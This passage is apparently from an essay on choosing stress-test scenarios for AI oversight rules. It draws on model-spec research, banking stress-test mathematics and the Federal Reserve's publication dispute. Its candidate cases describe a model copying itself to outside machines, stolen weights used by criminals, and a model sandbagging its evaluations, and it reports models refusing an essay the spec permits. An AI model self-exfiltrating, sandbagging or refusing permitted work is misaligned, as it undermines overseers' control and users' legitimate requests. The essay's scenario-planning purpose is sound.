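The last column matters most. When one model fails, the model may be at fault. But when five models give very different answers and all fail, the spec may be at fault, because a clear and consistent document should have allowed at least one of the answers. Such failures were 4.6 times as common in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as in the random sample. The rate rose from 0.7% where those models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most, more than 13 times as high. The paper's headline figure of 5 to 13 times comes from these two comparisons.

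Disagreement is therefore a good guide to where to look for faults, but it does not prove that one exists. Even among the most disputed scenarios, about nine in ten had at least one answer that passed. The results also depend heavily on the judges. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36%. When a flag from one judge was enough to fail an answer, the share of the most disputed scenarios in which every answer failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%.

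Zhang and colleagues then read some of the scenarios and found several kinds of fault:

- Two principles conflict. The spec tells models to assume that users mean well and also to avoid certain harms. For requests that could serve either research or misuse, helping breaks one principle and refusing breaks the other.
- A phrase has more than one reasonable meaning. Two models took opposite positions on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. The judges faulted both for failing to be objective, but the spec leaves it unclear what an objective answer would be.
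- The spec lacks detail. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered nothing, yet all the answers complied equally.
- Judges read the same principle differently. One model had helped a parent plan a science course that left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, while another thought that the omission was itself inaccurate.

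### From model specs to oversight rules

A designer can apply this method to a law or a safety framework by pairing clauses instead of values. A framework with 20 clauses has 190 pairs, so a model could draft a case for every pair in an afternoon, and a person could read them all. One pair might be "shut down a misbehaving model at once" and "preserve the evidence for investigators". The designer can then add pressure toward one side, as with the users who leaned one way. In one version, a large customer asks Larkfield to keep the model running, and in another, the head of security wants it off immediately.

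Several people or models should then read each case independently and answer a fixed set of questions: does the rule apply, what does it require, who has to do it, and by when? They should also name the clause they relied on, which makes it easier to tell real ambiguity from careless reading.

With only a few readers, a simple measure of disagreement is the share of pairs who give different answers. Suppose five readers are asked when New York's 72-hour period begins in the example where a developer learns the facts on Monday and makes its formal determination on Friday. If three say Monday and two say Friday, 6 of the 10 possible pairs disagree. If four say Monday and one says Friday, 4 of the 10 disagree. The designer can start with the cases where the largest share of pairs disagree.

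Interpreting an oversight rule is closer to the work of Zhang's three judges than to that of the twelve models, because the judges were interpreting a text while the models were behaving as their training had shaped them. Any two judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, and the researchers found that most disagreements came from different interpretations, not mistakes. Lawyers and duty engineers are still the better readers for an oversight rule because they will have to apply it. Models can sort the cases first and leave the disputed ones to them.

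The method will miss a gap when all the readers give the same answer. If a dangerous model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, every competent reader will agree that California's duties do not apply, even though this leaves the harm unaddressed. Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in the model spec. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the spec says that no topic is off limits and tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Either the spec or the models could be at fault, but a search for disagreement alone would have missed the case. Such a search is best at finding rules that conflict or have two readings, while cases that the rules do not cover are easier to find by starting from harm.

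Machine-written sets also underrepresent some topics. Zhang's collection contains too few scenarios about serious biological and chemical risks because safety measures blocked many of the requests to write them. Oversight scenarios can often avoid this problem because they don't need details of how a weapon works, only the fact that evaluators found or missed a dangerous ability.

Results can also depend on which answers a model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in specific dilemmas. When one large Llama model had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7. But when the models had those options in the dilemmas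 as well, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

Readers of an oversight rule should be able to answer "the rule doesn't settle this", because a forced yes or no would hide the ambiguity the designer is looking for. Asking again without that option is also useful, since an engineer in the middle of an incident will have to act. If readers first choose that answer and then split evenly between yes and no, staff will probably split too.

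### Six cases for Larkfield

These methods produce far more ideas than Larkfield can use, but six are enough to continue the example. All six are still sketches that describe institutions and decisions without explaining how anyone would misuse a model.

- K1 is an ordinary release. Evaluators find a dangerous capability in a new model, the safeguards are ready and work well, and the release committee meets on time with everyone present. Larkfield's rules were written for this case and ought to handle it. If they fail, either the framework has a very basic problem or the test does.

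- K2 is the hospital case. Larkfield's staff use an unreleased model for office work, and it disrupts a supplier's network on which a hospital depends. Nobody has tested the model because nobody plans to release it. The decision to examine is the manager's, when granting the model access, and the case breaks the claim that danger begins only with public release.

- K3 begins after a model has passed its test and gone on sale. An outside company combines it with other software, and the combination can do something dangerous that the model could not do alone. A customer tells Larkfield. The evaluators' result was correct for what they tested, and the framework requires tests only before release. Someone has to decide whether the old result still counts, and who may restrict a product that customers are already using.

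- K4 takes place on the day before a launch. A competitor has just released a similar model, and the sales team has promised customers a date. An evaluator reports a worrying result and asks for a delay, but the chair of the release committee is travelling and can't be reached. The deputy thinks that only the chief executive can stop the launch, while the chief executive assumes that the committee has already approved it. Nobody breaks a rule, and the model goes out.

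- K5 starts with an odd entry in a log. It could be a software fault, or a sign that a model is copying itself to machines outside the company. The engineer on duty records a fault, which is a reasonable reading of the evidence. If it is the wrong one, the copies will have spread to several other companies within 48 hours. The case puts two claims under pressure together, that staff will recognise a reportable incident and that the response will come before the harm spreads. Players should not learn at the start which reading is right.

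- K6 starts months after thieves copied a Larkfield model's weights. Larkfield investigated the theft and closed the matter because nobody had been hurt. A criminal group in another country now uses the model to attack local businesses, and that country's police ask Larkfield to stop it. Larkfield can't switch off copies that run on other people's machines, its government has no authority over them, and the foreign police do not know what the model can do. Working back from this harm exposes an assumption missing from Larkfield's list of five, that any harm will happen somewhere Larkfield, or someone it can call, has the power to stop it.

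## Choosing which cases to run

An exercise takes senior people away from their work for a day or more, so Larkfield probably can't run all six cases properly. It could choose by severity, by plausibility or by spread, meaning how much the cases differ from one another. These criteria often conflict. K6, in which criminals abroad use a stolen model, is more severe than K4, in which a launch goes ahead because nobody can reach the right person. But K4 could happen next month.

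International banking standards say that a stress scenario should be both plausible and severe, and should suggest ways to reduce the risk. Past bank tests show that hand-picked scenarios can do badly on plausibility and severity. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) replaced hand-picking with a calculation. Nobody has the data to do the same calculation for advanced AI, but some of the lessons still apply.

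### The worst case within a set distance

The calculation starts from risk factors, such as economic growth or an exchange rate. Past data show each factor's average, how widely it varies and how closely it moves with the others. The implausibility of a scenario is its distance from the averages, counted in standard deviations and adjusted for correlation. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance:

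distance(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ)]

Here r is the scenario, μ is the list of averages, and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much the factors vary and how they move together. The designer sets a limit on the distance and finds the scenario within it that causes the largest loss. A higher limit gives a harsher and less plausible worst case.

Take two factors, x and y, each with an average of zero and a variance of one. Their correlation is 0.5, the loss is x + y, and the limit is a distance of 2. The formula becomes:

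distance² = (x² − xy + y²) ÷ 0.75

The factors are interchangeable, so the worst case has x equal to y. Distance² is then x² ÷ 0.75, which reaches the limit of 4 when x² is 3. Both factors are therefore about 1.73, and the loss is 3.46. The table compares this case with scenarios a designer might choose by hand.

| Scenario | x | y | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case within the limit | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.46 |
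| Shock x, and let y follow as it usually does | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Shock x alone | 2 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| Move them in opposite directions | 2 | −2 | 4.00 | 0 |

Shocking one factor alone is both less plausible and less harmful than the worst case, though it looks like a cautious, simple test. When one factor rises sharply, the other usually rises too, so holding the other still is an odd assumption. Breuer and colleagues proved that if a designer fixes only some of the factors, no choice for the rest is more plausible than their expected values given the fixed ones.

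Scenario designers still commonly hold everything constant except the shock. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (Cai, Haugh and Li, 2026) found that this can badly understate risk, even for portfolios that look safe in a standard test. The paper also warns that expected values can mislead when losses do not grow in proportion to the shock, and recommends reporting a range of outcomes for each scenario.

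Breuer and colleagues tried their search on a simulated portfolio of 100 loans, worth €1 million in total, with an expected profit of about €16,000. They compared it with an obvious scenario chosen by hand, a 3% fall in GDP, at a distance of 5.42. When the loans were in Swiss francs and the borrowers were fairly risky, the fall in GDP reduced the expected profit by only about €50. In the worst case at the same distance, the portfolio lost about €98,000, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators required. The loss came from a stronger franc, which made the debts too expensive for the borrowers to repay.

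For the same kind of borrowers with loans in euros, GDP mattered most, and the hand-picked scenario came close to the worst case. A scenario that tests one portfolio well can therefore be useless for another. The same is true of oversight rules, which is a reason for developers to check scenarios borrowed from others against their own claims before using them.

The search also showed that the worst case can change direction when larger shocks are allowed, which would be hard to guess. For safer borrowers with franc loans, the worst case within a distance of 4 was a weaker franc, which reduced the bank's margin and cost it about €2,100. Within a distance of 6, the worst case was a much stronger franc, which cost the bank about €135,000. A designer who considered only moderate shocks would have prepared for a weaker franc and missed the much larger loss from a stronger one.

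Some of the harm appeared only when factors moved together. In the worst case for risky borrowers with euro loans, at a distance of 6, the change in GDP alone would have caused 62% of the loss, the change in interest rates alone 10%, and the combination of the two the other 28%. The same may be true of K5, where an engineer's hour of doubt and a slow approval might each be harmless alone.

Breuer and colleagues say that their method ensures no harmful but plausible scenario is missed. That is true only for the factors and losses that the modelers thought to include. For example, a search for the largest loss of capital would not have found Dexia's shortage of cash.

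### Fixing the loss instead

A reverse stress test can use the same mathematics. The designer fixes the loss and looks for the most plausible scenario that would cause it. Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir (2021), in *Analytical scores for stress scenarios*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the loss is a weighted sum of the factors:

most plausible scenario = q × CP ÷ (PᵀCP)

Here q is the chosen loss, P is the list of weights, and C again describes how the factors move together. In the two-factor example, both weights are 1. For a loss of 6, the formula gives a scenario with both factors at 3, at a distance of 3.46. Moving only one factor would take a shock of 6 to reach the same loss, at a distance of 6.93. For a loss of 3.46, both factors are at 1.73, as before, because finding the largest loss at a given distance and finding the shortest distance to that loss lead to the same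 scenario.

The reverse search suits a designer who knows which outcome is intolerable but not how severe a shock to imagine. It also shows, in terms a board can understand, how unusual conditions would have to become before the rules failed.

Cohort and colleagues use it to grade scenarios that already exist. They write for clearing houses, which guarantee trades in financial markets and keep a fund in case a member defaults. For each test portfolio, they find the scenario in the clearing house's set that causes the largest loss, then calculate the most plausible scenario that would cause at least as large a loss. The score is the first scenario's probability density divided by the second's. A score near 1 means that the clearing house's scenario is almost as plausible as any that would cause at least that loss.

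One study started with six interest-rate scenarios in which two groups of European bonds always moved in the same direction, then added four in which they moved in opposite directions. Across 264 test portfolios, the average score rose from 0.42 to 0.53. For one portfolio, the new scenario caused 2.2 times the loss of the old one and was about 19 times as plausible. Severity and plausibility conflict only after a designer has found the right direction to look in, and until then a more varied set of scenarios can improve both.

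Other evidence also supports spreading scenarios out. *Systematic Scenario Selection* (Flood and Korenko, 2013) recommends a sparse, evenly spaced grid of plausible scenarios to reduce blind spots. *Feds Can Bank on Better Stress Tests* (Morales) describes a study whose best model for choosing scenarios picked out the five worst outcomes about 95% of the time. The study's scenarios combined several shocks and captured heavier losses than the baseline scenarios of the CFTC, an American financial regulator. One of the researchers thought a few complex scenarios should be enough, which is encouraging for anyone who can run only three exercises.

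### Describing where a policy fails

These searches produce single scenarios. A rule-maker may care more about the whole range of conditions in which a policy fails, and scenario discovery is a way to find it. RAND researchers developed the method in the early 2000s, and Bryant and Lempert gave an influential account of it in 2010. ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, describe the main steps:

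1. Run a simulation of the policy many times, varying every uncertain input.
2. Mark the runs that matter, usually those in which the policy misses its goal.
3. Use an algorithm to find simple conditions on the inputs that pick out those runs.

The most common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes the thin slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining runs. It ends with a box, a set of ranges such as "more than 22 hours to notice". *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) defines the two main measures of a box. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures.

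The earlier example of a self-copying model is simple enough to simulate. Suppose that noticing can now take up to 30 hours and getting approval up to 20, while the shutdown still takes 10 hours and the copying 48. The response is late whenever noticing and approval together take more than 38 hours. With 6,000 runs spread evenly over the possible times, 720 fail. The table shows three boxes that an analyst might draw around the failed runs.

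| Time to notice | Time to approve | Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 18 hours | Over 8 hours | 1,440 | 720 | 100% | 50% |
| Over 22 hours | Over 12 hours | 640 | 560 | 78% | 88% |
| Over 24 hours | Over 14 hours | 360 | 360 | 50% | 100% |

A scenario writer would do better with the smallest box, because every case in it breaks the claim that the response comes in time. Someone writing a warning for staff might prefer the largest, which includes every failure. Although 12% of the runs fail, the real chance of failure may be different, because the analyst spread the runs evenly to explore the possibilities and real delays may be concentrated at either end of the range.

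None of the boxes is perfect, because the true boundary is diagonal and boxes have square corners. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that can draw slanted boundaries and found that it did no better than the established ones. Slanted boundaries can also be hard to explain, which matters because the method is meant to help people make decisions. Slides by Lempert (2016) reproduce a chart of this trade-off for an American energy policy, with separate curves for descriptions that use one, two, three or any number of conditions.

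Scenario discovery requires a simulation, though not probabilities. A spreadsheet is enough to simulate timing, but nobody has a trustworthy simulation of whether a deputy will overrule a chief executive, so the method can't be used on most of Larkfield's framework.

### Choosing for what the answer will teach

A test can also be a way to gather information. *Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2019) models a regulator who doesn't know how exposed each bank is to each risk. The regulator describes a scenario, the banks estimate their losses, and the regulator uses those estimates to decide where to intervene. The best scenario is the one whose estimates most improve that decision.

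A bank's answer depends on its true exposure, multiplied by the size of the shock, plus an error. A larger shock makes the exposure easier to see, but it also makes the error larger, because banks have little experience of extreme conditions. For one bank, one risk and a shock of size s, the noise settings behind one of the paper's charts give:

variance of the error = 1 + 0.05 × s⁵

If the regulator's uncertainty about the exposure starts with a variance of 1, a shock of size 1 reduces it to 0.51. A shock of 1.7 reduces it most, to 0.37. A shock of 3 leaves it at 0.59 and a shock of 5 at 0.86, so the regulator learns least from the most severe scenario. The exact numbers depend on the settings, but the pattern is believable for AI too. Staff can say fairly reliably whom they would call if a model broke into a supplier's network, but they would mostly be guessing about what they would do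 if the national power grid collapsed.

*Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2020), a set of slides on the same research, gives a risk more weight in the best scenario when the regulator is less certain about it, and also when exposure to it is a clue to other exposures in the same bank or others. A developer should likewise prefer a case whose result nobody can predict, and one that tests something many rules depend on, such as whether staff can reach a decision-maker at night.

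The cost of a remedy also matters. If reducing a risk is cheap, a regulator can order every bank to do it without learning which ones need it. Larkfield doesn't need an exercise to justify appointing a second deputy to its release committee. It should save exercises for deciding on expensive remedies, such as testing every model before staff can use it.

Parlatore and Philippon add in their 2019 draft that a scenario meant for learning need not be as plausible as one that decides whether a bank passes. This helps defend cases like K6, as long as nobody later treats the result as a grade. But their model assumes that banks answer every question as well as they can, and a developer that fears a bad result may not do so.

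### When nobody knows the probabilities

There is no covariance matrix for the factors in an advanced AI scenario. Even in the two-factor example, the worst loss within a distance of 2 rises from 2.83 if the factors are uncorrelated to 3.90 if their correlation is 0.9. Nobody could say which correlation is closer to the truth for factors such as how fast a model copies itself and how long engineers take to recognise it.

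When one factor in a case is changed, related factors should still change with it, because this requires only a rough idea of which factors tend to go together. If K5 happens on a public holiday, the cloud company will also be short of staff, and Larkfield's lawyers will be slow to reply. A writer who changes only the date makes the case easier and less believable.

Designers can also still compare the plausibility of some cases without using numbers. If two cases lead to the same harm, but one needs everything the other needs plus a further coincidence, the one with the extra coincidence can't be more likely. The designer should cut the coincidence unless it tests something. This is a modest version of the reverse search.

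Counting the unlikely events in each case is a poor way to rank unrelated cases, because the count depends on how finely the writer divides the story. The same theft could be one event ("thieves stole the weights") or three ("thieves bribed an employee, copied the weights and avoided the alarms"). Earlier versions of the worst-case search had a related problem because they limited the search region by its total probability instead of by distance. Breuer and colleagues describe two risk managers with the same bonds, one using 150 risk factors and the other 310. With a 95% region, the second manager's worst loss was 1.4 times as high, purely because of the extra detail.

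Without probabilities, a designer cannot be sure that the set includes the worst plausible case, but can still check that the cases differ from one another and that together they test every important claim. That makes spread the most useful of the three criteria for AI. Severity and plausibility become minimum requirements. The harm should be bad enough to need a response, and the players should be able to believe the story.

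### Planning by capability

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should stop ranking AI risks by likelihood and instead work out which abilities would help in many different crises, because even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as predicted. This would make governments much less dependent on choosing the right case. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, for example, but the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

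They would still write scenarios, but would choose them for variety. They sort the dangers into four classes: concentration of power, loss of control, the use of AI in biology, and the use of AI in cyberattacks. Within each class, they vary three features with two possible values each, such as whether the harm was intended, and find a scenario for each of the eight combinations. If several fit, they take the most severe. Declaring the features in advance makes any bias easier to see. They contrast this with the American government's 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of those concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from them.

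Raters next assess each government capability, such as containing a model that is already in use, against each scenario. They ask whether the capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They then score how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others. A government can search the resulting table for capabilities that help in most scenarios, or for those that matter only in the worst ones.

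In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model did so in 32%. These results are more illustrative than conclusive, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Scenarios within one class also differed about as much as scenarios from different classes, which supports varying the features of scenarios as well as the type of threat.

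The reply to this proposal is that only a concrete case shows how someone would apply a rule. A government may be able to make a cloud company shut down a model, but a rule can still fail because nobody knows which official signs the order, what evidence that official needs, or whether the company may wait for a court. In K6, even if every government involved scored well on containment, the foreign police would still not know whom to ask. The paper comes close to conceding this when it states that imagining one unreleased model escaping to rented computers is enough to determine who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need.

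The reply is right about how to find gaps in rules, but Mengesha and colleagues have the better argument about what to do afterwards, because few repairs to AI rules work as broadly as bank capital does. Testers can use concrete cases to find the gaps, then prefer repairs that would help in several cases, such as ensuring that staff can reach someone with authority at any hour.

Their sampling method also exposes a weakness in Larkfield's six candidate cases. Criminals intend the harm in K6, but no case includes a senior person inside Larkfield who wants the dangerous outcome. The procedures that produced the cases made it easy to imagine accidents, confusion and thieves. Larkfield should write a case about its own leadership before its next test.

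### Larkfield's selection

For now, Larkfield has to choose from the six. The table shows which of the framework's five claims each case tests.

| Case | 1. Danger begins only with release | 2. The test detects the capability | 3. Someone can stop a release | 4. Staff will recognise an incident | 5. The response comes in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1: ordinary release | – | – | – | – | – |
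| K2: hospital | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| K3: dangerous combination | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| K4: day before launch | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| K5: odd log entry | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| K6: stolen model abroad | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |

K1 has the most familiar story and tests nothing on the list. If Larkfield chose by plausibility alone, it might well run K1 and pass. If it chose the most severe case, it would probably run K6, which leaves claims 2 and 4 untested.

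Three cases are the fewest that cover all five claims. Only K3 tests claim 2, so it must be included. That leaves claims 1, 3, 4 and 5, which no single case covers. K6 covers all of them except claim 4, which either K2 or K5 can cover. No other pair works, because any pair without K6 misses at least one claim.

K5 is the better choice for an exercise. Much of what K2 would reveal is already clear from a careful reading of the framework, which requires nothing before release. But nobody can tell from the text whether an engineer will recognise what the odd log entry means, or how long approval will take. K5 tests both in the same case, where the two problems can make each other worse.

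Covering a claim once is a low standard, though. K6 tests claim 3 only broadly, because it is about who can stop a model that is already loose. K4 tests who can stop a launch, which is the narrower question the framework was written to answer. If Larkfield has time for a fourth exercise, it should be K4.

Even a well-chosen case can miss the gap it was written to find. Suppose each case has a 60% chance of exposing any false claim it tests. A false claim that Larkfield tests once then has a 40% chance of going unnoticed. Running all six cases would test claims 1, 3, 4 and 5 twice each, cutting that chance to 16% if the tests are independent. For claim 2, it would stay at 40% because only K3 tests that claim. A second case for claim 2 would therefore add more than another exercise about slow committees. It could feature a model that deliberately performs badly when evaluators test it, a defeater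 that K3 leaves out.

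## Deciding who writes the scenarios and what the tested party knows

Larkfield still has no scenario in which one of its own leaders wants the dangerous outcome. Its employees would find it hard to write one, because they would have to show their chief executive a draft about a reckless chief executive. An outsider could write more freely, but might not know which managers at Larkfield can overrule which. Few people have both the knowledge of an organisation and the freedom to embarrass it that a scenario writer needs.

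### Four possible authors

| Author | Knowledge of how the rules work in practice | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested party | Best | Weakest, since its staff gain from a pass | Complete |
| Its regulator | Good on the law and on how companies compare | Independent of the company, but not of politics | As much as the law gives it |
| A paid contractor | Good on exercises, but learns the rest from the client | Depends on who can cut the scenario | Whatever the client allows |
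| An independent body | Varies | Strongest, if its money comes from elsewhere | Often only published documents |

Parties that write their own test scenarios tend to make them easy, as the British banks in Haldane's story did. Self-interest may not be the only reason, because people inside a firm can also share its blind spots.

Other authors have also faced constraints. European supervisors left out a Greek default, probably for political reasons, and a shortage of FEMA money kept the evacuation out of the contractor IEM's Hurricane Pam scenario. SaferAI's reviewers could criticise AI developers freely but had to judge them by published documents.

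It makes sense for insiders to supply the facts and for an outsider to choose the harm and have the last word on the text. The insiders may correct errors but not make the scenario easier. In K5, for example, if Larkfield's head of security objects that a real log entry would look different, the writer should change the entry. If the objection is that no competent engineer would mistake it for a software fault, the writer should leave the case unchanged, because the exercise is meant to find out whether one would.

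A company can weaken a test even when an outsider writes it, by lobbying over it or by preparing only for that test. American banks and their regulator have spent two years arguing over how much the banks should see in advance.

### Why the banks sued

Since 2020 the Federal Reserve's annual stress test has helped to set how much capital each large bank must hold. The bank's result determines its stress capital buffer, which has a floor of 2.5%:

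buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the scenario + four quarters of planned dividends

All the terms are percentages of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9% in the scenario and plans dividends worth 0.5% has a buffer of 3.5%. If it has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point of the buffer is $5 billion of capital, so the details of the scenario and the loss models matter a great deal to its shareholders.

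Before the dispute, the Federal Reserve published its scenarios by 15 February each year, along with a description of its models. It did not publish the models in full or ask for comments on the scenarios. In December 2024 it announced that it would do both. Several bank trade associations sued that month. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025), the plaintiffs included the American Bankers Association, the Ohio Bankers League and the Bank Policy Institute.

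In a joint letter, SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, and other trade groups argue that the models and scenarios have the force of law because they impose binding capital requirements. American agencies normally have to publish binding rules in draft and consider public comments. The groups also invoke the constitutional right to due process.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 for a proposal that gave the banks most of what they wanted. Under the proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Fed would publish full documentation of its models every year and invite comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. The Fed also asked whether to write the models into its regulations, which would have made them about as hard to change as the formula supervisors once used for Fannie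 Mae and Freddie Mac.

### The case for publication

The fairness argument for publication is the easiest to accept. A bank that has to hold another $5 billion because of an equation can reasonably ask to see it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also presented publication as a matter of accountability, saying that officials had known of the banks' concerns for years and should not have waited for the threat of a lawsuit (Federal Reserve, 2025). According to the proposal, banks can also plan their lending better if they understand their future requirements.

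Publication should also help people find errors. The Federal Reserve tried this by opening its 2026 scenarios to comment from 24 October to 1 December 2025. It received five comments and answered them in its *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026). One commenter noticed that an equation in the model guide had a plus sign where it needed a minus. Another, trying to reproduce the scenario, calculated that the economy should shrink by about 4.1%, not the published 4.8%. The Federal Reserve explained that the model also used inputs from the baseline forecast and published the missing details.

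Those readers clearly checked the mathematics carefully. But the wrong sign appeared only in the public document. The model that produced the scenarios had always used the right one, so the correction changed no bank's result. This consultation is therefore modest evidence in favor of publishing, and it covered only the scenarios and the model behind them. The much larger set of loss models, where an error could cost a bank billions, went through a separate consultation.

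### Barr's case against it

Barr, who was still on the Federal Reserve's board, voted against the proposals. He compared full publication to handing out exam questions in advance and argued that the banks already received plenty of information.

Barr also objects that if every material change to a model needs a round of public comment, supervisors will make fewer changes and the models will fall behind the risks. He expects the comments to be one-sided, because a bank has every reason to object when a model overstates its losses and none to point out where the model understates them. If supervisors respond to the objections they receive, each round could make the test a little weaker, which Barr calls a one-way ratchet.

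The remaining objections are about how banks would behave. Once banks know which assets have small losses in the models, many of them may buy the same ones, which would make the whole system more fragile. They may also spend less on managing their own risks and hold less capital above the requirement.

The comments on the 2026 scenarios give some support to the idea of a ratchet. One commenter called the severe scenario implausibly harsh. Another wanted the extra interest that companies pay on medium-grade bonds, compared with government bonds, to peak at 4.8 percentage points instead of 5.7. No commenter asked for a fundamentally different kind of scenario, but one objected to the whole process, warning that banks would now influence the severity of their own test and that scenarios would become repetitive.

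The Federal Reserve did not soften the main numbers. It kept the 5.7-point peak and the 10% peak in unemployment, and the fall in share prices grew from 54% in the draft to 58% in the final version. But its changes to a separate shock for banks with large trading operations reduced the assumed losses on some mortgage securities and commodities. One round is too few to establish a ratchet, particularly since new economic data also changed the numbers.

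### Macro hedges

Barr's best evidence that banks prepare for the test instead of the danger is that some of them bought "macro hedges" in the late 2010s. These were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession resembling the stress scenario. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and at some banks they cut projected losses by billions of dollars.

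Suppose a bank with $500 billion of weighted assets would lose $20 billion in the scenario, or 4% of those assets. It pays $50 million for a six-month contract that would return $5 billion in a crash. The projected loss falls to $15 billion, or 3%, and the bank can hold $5 billion less capital.

The purchase improved the bank's score far more than its safety, because a real recession may last two years. When the contract expires, the bank has to buy another from investors who can now see the recession coming, and the price may be ten or fifty times higher. If the bank can't afford that, it is left without the contract or the capital.

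Supervisors eventually dealt with these hedges. The episode is strong evidence against predictable tests but weaker evidence against publication, because it happened under the older system, when supervisors disclosed less. The scenario was always a deep recession, so banks could guess the next one without seeing the full models. Keeping a scenario secret does little to prevent rehearsal if it resembles last year's.

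The new system makes some guesses unnecessary. The proposal included a formula for the fall in share prices when the market has been rising:

fall in share prices = 50% + half of the past year's rise, with at most 10 percentage points added

After a year in which shares rose 16%, the formula in the Federal Reserve's scenario has them fall by 58%. Anyone can work this out from the financial pages before the Federal Reserve publishes the scenario. The formula serves a good purpose by making the test harsher when prices are high and the danger of a crash is probably greater. But one commenter warned that formulas like this would make the test easier to game and give the public "false comfort".

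Banks also had time to rearrange what they owned before the 2026 test, because the draft scenarios came out 68 days before its starting date of 31 December. *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, a legal summary, reports that Governor Lisa Cook recognised the risk that they would do so, but thought the board had reduced it for that year by leaving the banks' buffers unchanged. The proposal would move the starting date to 30 September. If the scenarios still came out in October, a bank could no longer adjust its holdings for that year's test after seeing them.

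### What the Federal Reserve decided

The Federal Reserve Board settled the 2026 scenarios on 4 February and froze the capital buffers until 2027. Bowman said in the Federal Reserve's announcement (2026) that waiting would let staff correct any faults the public found in the models. Barr (2026) dissented from both decisions in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, arguing that the freeze was the stagnation that publication was bound to cause and that recent changes to the models had weakened the test.

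In June's stress test, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform, according to Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026). That fits Barr's complaint but doesn't prove it, because the banks may have been stronger, and unemployment had to rise less to reach 10% than it did the year before. The Federal Reserve (2026) described the models as largely unchanged.

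The Federal Reserve finalized the rules on 30 September, again by a 6–1 vote, as Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The fullest account, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (in Chinese), describes them as largely the same as the proposals. The Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This should make hedging against the test harder if the two shocks differ.

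From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's last two results. If a bank's result jumps from 3% to 5% for one year and then returns to 3%, its requirement will rise by one point for two years instead of two points for one year. The Federal Reserve expects its changes to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. The drawback is that when a test uncovers a new weakness, the requirement reflects only half of it in the first year.

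The bank associations welcomed the rules, and Barr cast the only vote against them. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at the campaign group Better Markets, went further and argued that the exercise was so hollow that the board should stop using it to set capital.

### Separating the test from the penalty

Barr had suggested much the same a year earlier. The proposal relies on the banks' own legal argument that supervisors must publish the models and scenarios because the results set binding requirements. If the results no longer set those requirements, supervisors would no longer have to publish them.

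Ordinary regulation would then set the buffers. Barr thought the present 2.5% minimum would probably suit most of the tested banks outside the very largest group. The largest banks, which do a lot of trading, would need more, perhaps through a requirement linked to their trading risks. Supervisors could run several scenarios a year, change the models as needed and still publish each bank's results. If the tests repeatedly showed that the general requirement was too low, the board could raise it through the usual public process. In exceptional cases it could order an individual bank to hold more.

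Barr admits that the buffers would fit each bank less closely. A bank could also dismiss a bad result more easily, although publishing it would still put pressure on the bank through its investors. Barr has the better argument about how to find weaknesses, and the banks have the better one about how to treat a company fairly when a result costs it money. The conflict comes largely from using one test for both purposes.

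AI regulators can still avoid this conflict, because none of the main AI laws attaches an automatic penalty to a scenario test. If a legislature required developers to pass such a test before releasing a model, they could make the same argument as the banks and demand to see the scenarios first. A regulator that mainly wants to find gaps should not fine developers for their test results. It can still require them to fix the problems found, and penalize them if they don't.

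### Between secrecy and publication

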